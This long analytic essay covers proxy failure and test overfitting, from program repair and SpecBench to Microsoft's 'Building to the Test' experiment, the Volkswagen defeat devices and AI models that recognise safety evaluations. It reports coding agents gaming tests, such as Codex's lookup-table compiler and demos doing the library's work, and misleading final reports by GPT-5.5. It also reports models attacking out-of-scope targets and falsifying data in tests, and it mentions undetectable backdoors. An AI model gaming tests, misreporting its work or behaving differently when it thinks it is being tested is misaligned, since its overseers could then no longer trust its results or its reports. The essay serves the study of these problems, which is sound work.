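| 100 | 25 | −25 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 100 | −40 | −0.33 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi's result covers cases like the first three rows, where quality varies more than the error. The gain is then always positive, and the dependence changes only how much of the score reflects real quality. A negative covariance can even help, because a program must be very good to score high when its error tends to lower its score. The last row doesn't meet their condition, because the error varies more than quality does. The worst programs there have the largest errors, so choosing a higher score means choosing a worse program, even without a heavy tail.

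The second result concerns a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is lower. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/m<sup>b−1</sup>. Here b is a different quantity, which is larger for lighter tails. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to an eighth if b is 4. A lighter tail therefore does more harm, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. This is because, when large errors are rarer, a program that has one is more likely to be among the very worst.

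This is a single constructed example, and nobody knows how often real measures behave like it. But it shows that a tester cannot judge the danger from the size of the errors alone, and also needs to know which programs have them.

### Schools, markets and animal signals

John and colleagues argue that a single process, which they call *proxy failure*, underlies Goodhart's law in fields as different as education, business and biology. They expect pressure towards it whenever someone or something rewards or selects by the proxy and the proxy can be raised in ways that do not serve the goal. A more complicated system is likely to have more of these ways, and they are often easier than serving the goal. The pressure does not always lead to proxy failure, and even when it does, the proxy may remain partly informative.

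In schools, rewards for high test scores lead teachers to teach to the test. Grades also drift upwards, and no single institution can easily stop this. Princeton University tried, but other universities did not follow. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up.

Businesses have similar trouble with their measures. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. A large bank rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches. Economists who model such schemes have repeatedly found that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward for it should be. John and colleagues say this is why so many companies pay fixed wages.

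In animals the process can happen without intention. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males, and biologists often take the red pigment as a sign of health. Some male fish have evolved a different red pigment that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes the same amount of pigment look brighter. Newborn opossums must crawl to their mother's teats, and one biologist watched 18 compete for 13 teats. The race seems to select for healthy young, but it also favours a weak infant that has put most of its growth into its forearms.

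One thing that can keep a signal informative despite this pressure is a direct causal link to the goal, which makes the signal hard to fake. Biologists call such a signal an *index*. For a program, the closest equivalent is an exhaustive test suite.

Passing a test is also better evidence of a correct program when faking a pass takes more work than earning one. Suppose a contract is worth ten weeks' pay and a correct program takes eight weeks to write. If a program that merely fools the tests would take twelve weeks, a dishonest contractor gains nothing by writing one, and a pass is good evidence. If it would take only one week, a pass is poor evidence. The total work needed to pass matters less than the difference between the work of faking a pass and the work of earning one. Biologists disagree about how much of this applies to animals. Some treat costly signalling as an established principle,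 while others call it an erroneous hypothesis and think many displays persist only because mates like them.

Competition can either worsen or limit the distortion of a score. When programmers or AI companies compete for a score, they have more reason to distort it. But when the organisations that use the score also compete, those with misleading measures are at a disadvantage. John and colleagues observe that a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and that a bird species whose ornaments become too cumbersome may die out. Such corrections can be slow and damaging. They also protect only the goal that the competition rewards, so a profitable factory can still pollute a river.

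People can also care about the goal itself. A programmer who has to get up at night when the program fails has a reason to fix defects that no test would reveal. John and colleagues suggest that a shared sense of purpose can give a company's employees a similar reason, and warn that relying heavily on measured rewards can weaken that sense of purpose.

When people find a way to inflate a proxy measure, its users raise the standard or add criteria, and people often find a way around those too. John and colleagues call this the *proxy treadmill*. The successive versions of SWE-bench look a little like it, although most of their repairs addressed mistakes in the tests and instructions rather than deliberate exploitation.

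### Objections to a single mechanism

In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Kapeller and colleagues objected that a proxy can fail in other ways. John and colleagues largely agreed in their reply, and they now distinguish *closed* proxy failure, in which optimization makes the proxy worse, from *open* failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with. Psychological tests without evidence of construct validity can be an example of open failure. A test suite that never tries a numeric password is another, if the programmers were not tailoring their code to the tests.

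Relying more on the proxy may still help with an open failure, as when a weak suite finds some defects and a team runs it on more of its programs. With a closed failure, greater reliance tends to make the problem worse. The two are not always easy to tell apart. John and colleagues class poor psychological tests as open failure if the researcher wants to understand a trait, but as closed failure if competition to publish favours tests that are easy to score.

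Among the other commentators, Bartlett objected to equating a person's deliberate choice of actions with the natural selection of traits. John and colleagues replied that they claim only that the two function alike, which is enough to explain why proxies fail in both. Moldoveanu suggested that proxies also fail because the people being evaluated usually understand the task better than their evaluators. John and colleagues accepted that this is likely in many cases. Fernández-Dols blamed goals that nobody can fully reach, such as justice, and thought that proxies for them create an illusion of progress. John and colleagues conceded that some goals deserve to be abandoned, but maintained that an imperfect proxy for a worthy goal is still worth improving.

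These objections weaken the claim that one mechanism explains every bad proxy, but not the narrower claim that rewarding a measure creates pressure to raise it with the least effort. The narrower claim does not predict how large the effect will be in a given case. John and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal model of their unified mechanism.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

If a suite tries every possible input and has a sound oracle, passing it is the same as being correct, so optimizing for a pass does not harm correctness. If the measure is inexact, optimization still helps on average as long as measurement errors are small compared with real differences in quality, very large errors are rarer than very good programs, and the worst programs do not get the largest errors. These conditions concern only the quality that the suite is supposed to measure, and work on the tests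 can still take time away from other things.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this problem with two valuable things, x and y, whose total value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> cannot exceed 20. For a program, x could be correct results on the tested inputs, and y could be how easy the code is to maintain. The total is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. Maximizing x alone raises x to 4.25 but leaves y at 0, for a total of only 4.25.

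Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. A project that starts with 2 of each (a total of 4) ends up slightly better off, while one that starts with 3 of each (a total of 6) ends up much worse off. Even in the second project, optimization helps at first because some resources are unused, so x can rise to 3.58 without reducing y, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, each gain in x requires a reduction in y.

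Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that in such models, maximizing the proxy eventually reduces everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that this leaves things worse than before if a neglected quality was already present and losing it would outweigh any gain elsewhere. The result does not predict how soon the harm begins. Neth also gives a rule for deciding whether to adopt a better measure. People should pursue the true goal if doing so would sacrifice less value than maximizing the proxy would.

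Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until things seem to be getting worse overall, and then looking for a better proxy. Noticing the decline requires at least a vague sense of the goal that is independent of the proxy, because the proxy will still be improving. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the point at which further optimization becomes harmful cannot be located in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimization. They worry that a capable system might resist correction by the time the harm becomes visible.

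They are right that nobody can calculate the turning point without knowing how the errors are distributed. They also call harmful over-optimization the plausible default, because nobody has shown that the errors of AI systems meet the conditions for a better outcome. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence that the errors are of the harmful kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

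A software team can check independently whether programs meet the goal by withholding some tests from the search. In the selection example, search against the first suite left 100 correct programs and 4,950 wrong ones. If 2% of those wrong programs also pass a second suite that the tool never used, 99 of them remain, and the share of correct programs rises from 2% to about 50%. The gain will be smaller if both suites miss the same defects, because wrong programs that pass the first will then often pass the second. It will also shrink if the tool starts using the second suite's results to choose its next change.

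## Coding agents checked in ways they could not optimize for

The second suite in the selection example consisted of *held-out tests*, which the person or AI agent writing the program never sees, though they can run the other, visible tests as often as they like. The name comes from the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to judge a model. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 90% of the held-out ones probably does the job in general. If it passes only 20% of the held-out ones, its visible score is poor evidence that it works beyond the visible tests.

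### Automated program repair

Researchers ran into this problem years before language models could write useful programs. GenProg, a repair tool, takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It generates random patches by deleting code and copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It favours patches that pass more tests and recombines them until one passes every test or time runs out. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

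Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the tests on the 414 patches behind that claim. Only 110 gave the right output for every test. Most of the test scripts for the image library libtiff had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal of success. When GenProg patched the programming language PHP, the patched version also ran the test script, and GenProg could count a crash of that script as a pass.

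Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 patches and judged 5 to be correct, covering two bugs. 104 of the patches only removed functionality. Often the suite had a single test for some feature, that test failed, and the patch eliminated the failure by removing the feature. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a known security hole. To see how much GenProg's elaborate search had contributed, they built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

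The researchers also gave GenProg stronger tests that rejected its wrong patches. It produced new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong, and after the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. The correct repairs were probably not among the changes GenProg could make, or its search was too inefficient to find them. Stronger tests could not solve either problem, but they did stop GenProg from producing harmful patches.

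In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues used held-out tests to measure the problem. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in a first programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the requirements and the other generated mostly by a tool from a correct solution. GenProg repaired programs using the instructor's suite, and the researchers scored its patches on the other. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, GenProg was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

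One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program failed on 2, 0 and 1, where the answer is 1. GenProg tried to repair it using the six generated tests, and one of its patches in effect added the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". The patched program passes all six tests because only one has a second number smaller than the first, and the third number in that test happens to be the median. Given 6, 2 and 8, however, the program returns 8 instead of 6. It fails two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's original failed one.

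The students' own corrections overfitted too, and the difference in overfitting between them and the tools was not statistically significant. The students never saw the instructor's tests, but they could submit as many versions as they liked, and a grading program showed them how many tests the latest one passed. Tests are no longer held out once the programmer can keep checking the score, even if their contents stay hidden.

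Later studies of repair tools also found that most test-passing patches were wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) classifies 11 of 84 patches as correct and 61 as incorrect. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study of C programs in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted the tests.

Language models are much better at repair than GenProg. The largest audit of SWE-bench rejected 19.8% of passing patches, compared with about 95% for GenProg, although the bugs and the checks were different. But patches that pass the tests can still be wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes how code that a model has revised to pass one set of tests can fail hidden ones. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) examines three language models' repairs of Java bugs and also reports unsound repairs among patches that passed every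 available test.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the held-out design to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). An AI coding agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and the visible tests, then writes and revises the program over many rounds. Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

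Each visible test checks one feature, while held-out tests combine several. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups. A held-out test may need all three in one query, such as a list of departments with more than ten employees. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both suites. The researchers measure the gap between the two pass rates. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The database handled each command in separate code, and its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

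Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent they ran with several models. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27 points and specifies that this is the growth at the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grows with size, but the paper gives no rate for it. The fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so size alone is a poor guide to the gap in any particular program. In the worst cases, the gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000.

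Some of the growth may come from thinner testing. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests and those over 25,000 lines average 54, although the average reference program grows from 5,100 lines to 45,600. That is about one test per 100 lines in the small programs and one per 840 in the large ones. A real project whose test suite grew along with its code might have a smaller gap.

Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had gaps. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with each of three methods of choosing which version of a program to improve next. Longer searches did not reliably help. The typical gap never closed, and the gap in the worst runs often grew, perhaps because agents added a separate fix for each failing visible test without improving the structure that the features share.

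An earlier version of the work found a steeper rise on a different task, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the small program alone, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. The share of tasks where the visible score improved but the held-out score did not rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. However, a small program can become genuinely faster and still make no difference to a training run that spends little time on it.

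### Whether a gap shows gaming

Zhao and colleagues use the gap to measure *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. In one clear case, the task was to write a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" then recognized each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

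A gap can also arise without any gaming, because SpecBench's held-out tests are harder as well as unseen. Suppose a program handles each of three features correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It will pass about 90% of the single-feature tests, but only 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, of the tests that need all three. The gap is 17 points even if the agent never looked at a test. The larger gaps of weaker models fit this explanation at least as well as they fit gaming. Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits were rare. They attribute most of the failures to features that did not work together or to neglected edge cases, and do not count the database with separate commands as a deliberate exploit.

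Making some combined tests visible can separate inability from a lack of feedback. If the agent then does better on the unchanged held-out suite, it already had the ability. Zhao and colleagues tried this with mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about 9 points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found those combinations hard to implement.

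Another way is to hold out new tests that are no harder than the visible ones, each covering one feature but with different inputs. The lookup table would fail these tests, and the database with separate commands would pass. SpecBench does not include such a suite. Smith and colleagues came closer, since neither of their suites was meant to be harder than the other. A control group of agents that never saw the visible tests would also help. If their programs showed the same gap between the two suites, optimizing for the visible tests could not be the cause.

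Researchers can also look at how an agent arrived at its program. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used an automated reviewer to check the actions of one of its models during training on SWE-bench-like tasks. The reviewer flagged 30% of attempts for overfitting to visible tests. These attempts passed the final tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Overfitting may not have caused the lower pass rate, because harder tasks could both lower it and lead the model to fit the visible tests. In another 4.3% of attempts, the model had retrieved an existing solution, and these passed 72.3% of the time. Held-out tests cannot detect this kind of cheating, because a correct program passes them whether the agent wrote it or copied it.

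Sometimes a gap between visible and held-out scores comes from a requirement that nobody was measuring, rather than from gaming or inability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, under human supervision. The compiler passes all of GCC's "torture" suite, a collection of more than 900 demanding C programs, and nobody had optimized it for SpecBench. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks only valid programs, so these failures did not lower the compiler's score on it.

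Even the 83.3% is probably too high, because 150 of the 299 tests come from the torture suite, which the compiler was built against. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the rest. A test is held out only if the developer didn't work with it, so the same suite can be held out for one program and not for another.

### Building to the test

In an experiment at Microsoft, the second check was an inspection of the code. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave AI agents the code of a web page table whose rows can be selected and sorted and whose columns can be resized. The table was written in React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to write an equivalent for another framework, Angular, as a *library*, which is code that other programmers can reuse in their own applications. The React version was the specification, so its behavior counted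 as correct, including its bugs.

The test suite has 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser and check that it behaves like the original. The React version passes all of them. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests need a *demo*, a small application that shows tables on the screen. A demo is supposed to use the library, as a customer's application would.

The experiment had three conditions:

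- **No tests:** the agent had to verify its work in its own way and decide when it was finished.
- **Tests with a warning:** the agent could run the 222 tests, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning:** the instructions told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Agents with access to the tests saw only the tests' names and results. The researchers used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran each model three times in each condition, for a total of 18 runs. They then checked whether the demo in each run called the library or used its own code for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

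| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run | Parts done by the demo, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | No demo |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | No demo |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, no demo |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
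| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents without the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries. They wrote small tests of their own, which did not use the table as a user would. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it, and its library lacked 33 of the 222 behaviours.

With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, and its library scored 161. In 7 of the 12 runs, the demo did some of the library's work, a total of 20 parts. For 12 of these parts, the library had code that the demo never called, and for the other 8 it had none.

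More browser tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the demo does behave like the original. The test results are accurate for the demo, but the task was to deliver a library.

### Disabling the library

To confirm what they had read in the code, Ma and colleagues used *ablation*, which means disabling one internal part to see whether the behaviour depends on it. They compared two runs, one with each model, that had both scored 222. For column resizing, the procedure was as follows:

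1. Find the library function that stores a column's new width.
2. Replace its contents with an instruction to do nothing, but keep its name and inputs so that the program still compiles.
3. Run the 29 tests of resizing again on the agent's own demo.
4. Compare the result with the score before the change.

In the Claude run, the score fell from 29 to 17, so the demo depended on the library. The 17 tests that still passed presumably check things that do not require changing a column's width. In the GPT-5.5 run, the score stayed at 29 because the demo had its own function for resizing columns and never used the library's.

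An unchanged score alone would mean little, because the change might not have affected any program. The Claude run is therefore a necessary control. Ma and colleagues read the code and concluded that the demo did not use 12 of the library's parts. They disabled all 12, and no score changed. When they disabled three parts that a demo did use, some tests failed each time.

| Part disabled | Does the demo use it? | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
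|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing (Claude) | Yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Keyboard navigation (Claude) | Yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Keyboard navigation (GPT-5.5) | Yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| 12 parts in five runs | No | All | All |

The ablation shows that the tests never depended on the 12 unused parts, but not whether those parts work. Finding out would require writing a new demo that uses them and running the tests on it. The researchers wrote such demos for the libraries from the runs without tests, because those agents had not supplied any.

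This also means the scores in the three conditions are not strictly comparable. The researchers' demos always called the library, so in the runs without tests a demo could not do the library's work itself. An error in one of these demos initially raised a score from 148 to 170, and Ma and colleagues estimate that up to 8 tests per run may still be misjudged. It is fairer to compare whether the library contained the necessary code at all, which it did for 23 of 24 parts in the runs without tests and 40 of 48 in the runs with them.

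### Choice, inability and false reports

Inability does not explain Claude's results, because in four of its six runs with the tests, the demo used the library throughout and scored 222. GPT-5.5's case is less clear. Its best score with a demo that relied fully on the library was 173, so the experiment never showed that it could write a complete library. It could at least have put the code in the library, as it did in every run without the tests.

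Some of the agents' notes show that they were working towards the tests. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library had no code for selection, sorting or resizing. But Claude also wrote about finding out the minimum that the tests required, in a run where the demo used the library for everything. Such notes are therefore weak evidence of what an agent will deliver.

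The final reports were worse because they misrepresented the code. After the run just described, GPT-5.5 announced that it had implemented the table's "component library". In another run, it reported standalone table components with sorting, selection and resizing. In fact it had written a single application file of 1,758 lines and no library. A third report listed services for selection, sorting and sizing, followed by "222 passed". Those services existed, but the tests had never used them, so the report was misleading rather than plainly false.

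Ma and colleagues consider two explanations. The agents may have known that the tests were only a proxy and exploited them anyway, or they may not have noticed the difference between what they had built and what the task required. The notes support the first explanation and the final reports support the second, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

It also covers only one task, one command-line tool and two models, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model had only three runs per condition, so a difference such as Claude's 0 of 3 with the warning and 2 of 3 without it could easily be chance. The instructions for those two conditions also differed in other ways. Ma and colleagues claim to have shown that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

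## What outputs alone cannot distinguish

The tests in Microsoft's experiment could not tell a demo that used the library from one that did much of the library's work itself, for a reason that applies to any system:

1. A finite set of queries shows how a system behaves only on those queries.
2. Many different systems give the same outputs on those queries and different outputs on others.
3. Somebody who has only the outputs has no grounds for treating these systems differently.

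So outputs alone cannot single out the sound one.

A calculator that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million possible input pairs. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 of them. A program that adds will pass, but so will one that stores the 10,000 tested sums in a table and returns 0 for every other pair. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 1,998, so there are 1,999 possible answers for each of the 990,000 untested pairs. Addition is therefore only one of 1,999<sup>990,000</sup> different functions that pass all the tests.

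Choosing each sum based on earlier answers does not help, because some table matches any list the tester ends up with. But if the tester picks the sums at random, a table made beforehand would almost certainly fail. The argument shows that wrong systems with these outputs exist, not that the tester probably has one.

Only exhaustive testing escapes the argument, and only if the system always answers a given input in the same way.

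### What simplicity and origin rule out

Someone who buys a calculator has good reason to ignore the 1,999<sup>990,000</sup> rival functions that also fit the tests. Nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of numbers that no short program could produce, and the buyer knows that engineers designed the device to add. A table of all million sums would take 11 million bits, while a circuit that adds needs only about 50 logic gates. If the chip is too small to hold the table and its answers keep coming out right, it is almost certainly adding.

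A counting argument gives simplicity an exact weight. Suppose the tester knows that a program is at most 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters. There are fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> such programs. One that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs passes *k* random tests with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that any of these wrong programs passes is less than

2<sup>1001</sup> × 0.99<sup>k</sup>

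This falls below 5% at about 70,000 tests. After that many passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program is wrong on less than 1% of inputs of the tested kind. The rule of three needs only 300 tests to support the same claim, but it is invalid if somebody picked the program because it passed. The counting argument still holds in that case because it allows for a search through every short program.

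The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the length of the program. For an AI model whose weights fill 100 billion bits, the same guarantee would take about 7 trillion random tests, unless someone could show that the model has a much shorter description.

Choosing the simpler system can also mean choosing the wrong one. "Divisible by 4" is a shorter leap-year rule than the correct one, and the faulty midpoint line in Java's binary search is shorter than its replacement. In SpecBench, Codex's table of stored outputs was less than half as long as the real compiler it replaced.

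Knowing how a system was made is often better evidence than its outputs, but it requires a maker who is honest and understands the system. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can hide behaviour in a trained model that no feasible set of queries will reveal. In special cases, no feasible inspection of the model will reveal it either.

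The objection therefore works well for a pocket calculator but badly for a large model produced by automatic training. Even confidence in the calculator comes partly from facts about its chip and designers, not from its outputs alone.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

A system can also behave differently under test than in use, and the best-documented example is a car. Before selling a model in the United States, a manufacturer must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets federal emission standards. The official test is a fixed laboratory procedure, so a car's sensors can detect signs that it is being tested.

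Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The software used signals including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. These gases contribute to ozone and fine particles, and researchers have linked exposure to such pollutants with asthma attacks and premature deaths.

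The laboratory results were accurate, because the cars were clean during the test. But the cars polluted in all normal driving, so the defect was not rare like the one in FFmpeg. Repeating the official test any number of times would not have revealed it.

Measurements on the road led to the discovery of the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesels: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The work, which DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates to 2014, produced puzzling results on the road and in the laboratory. These results did not prove that anybody had cheated, but they led EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act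 Violations*, the two agencies demanded an explanation for the emissions, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices", the legal term for anything that bypasses a required part of the emission controls.

EPA's first notice, on 18 September 2015, covered roughly 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines from model years 2009 to 2015. A second notice, on 2 November, initially covered 3.0-litre engines from model years 2014 to 2016, which emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. On 19 November Volkswagen officials told EPA that all the company's 3.0-litre diesel models in the United States had contained a defeat device since 2009. The final total was about 590,000 vehicles.

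In June 2016 Volkswagen reached a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the smaller engines. In January 2017 it agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil settlements and a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It then pleaded guilty to three felonies, which the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* lists as conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements.

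A week after its first notice, EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance programmes.

### What a recognised test is worth

A diesel with Volkswagen's cheating software was as likely to pass the laboratory test as a clean one, so by Bayes' theorem a pass did not change the odds that the car had the software.

Partial recognition does less damage. Suppose that an unsafe system fails 1% of the tests that it does not recognise and none of those that it does, that it recognises a fixed share of tests at random, and that a safe system always passes. A tester who starts with even odds sees 1,000 passes in a row:

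| Share of tests recognised | Chance that the unsafe system passes all 1,000 | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 40% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 90% | 36.8% | 26.9% |
| 99% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The tests still work well when the system recognises 40% of them. The figures are too optimistic if recognition is not random, for instance if the system recognises exactly the tests on which it would otherwise misbehave.

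One test that cheating software does not recognise can provide more evidence than any number of tests that it does. For example, an inspector might think that one car model in 100 has cheating software, and use a road test that 95% of honest models pass and 95% of cheating models fail (these rates are invented). A pass lowers the probability of cheating from 1% to about 0.05%. A fail raises it only to about 16%, because honest models far outnumber cheating ones. After a fail, the inspector would have good reason to demand an explanation, but not yet to accuse anybody.

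### AI models that recognise evaluations

Safety tests for AI models are often staged. Testers give a model an invented job at an invented company, with an opportunity to misbehave, and watch what it does. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), an article about the *system card* (technical report) that Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the model often understood that it was in a test. The model told the researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

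The usual way to measure this is to search a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such measurements. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model for deception and sabotage and found these remarks in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%.

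OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings, including that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and performed about as well on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Mowshowitz expects that without a change of course, later versions will always know when they are being tested. This prediction extrapolates from a few models, although the trend is in that direction.

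These rates exclude cases where a model recognises a test without writing it down, so true recognition could be higher. This matters because, in the table above, the tests are still useful at 40% recognition but nearly worthless at 99%. Models can also suspect a test when the work is real. OpenAI found signs of this suspicion in 0.76% of cases when it looked at real work its staff had given to AI agents.

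It is harder to establish how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. One of OpenAI's tests is a very difficult hacking exercise that includes a honeypot, an off-limits server made deliberately easy to break into. GPT-6 Astra never tried to exploit it, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is weak evidence of better behaviour because the set-up looks contrived and, in at least half of its attempts, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. But a model can reason about grading without spotting the trap. According to OpenAI, Astra mostly wondered whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built. If recognition alone produced good behaviour, Sol should have done better than it did.

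Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked targets outside the exercise, such as simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. The institute adds that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated just before causing real security incidents, so such a belief is no safeguard against real harm.

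Tests built from real work come closest to observing a model in actual use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo that step with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have explained why it had fewer flags. But after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. OpenAI also asked a model to pick out the real version from each pair of real and simulated endings. It chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

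This is reasonable evidence that the newer model misbehaves less often in that kind of work, and that recognising tests aloud does not explain the improvement. It does not rule out that the model recognised tests without saying so. Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra often recognised the tests and time was short, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

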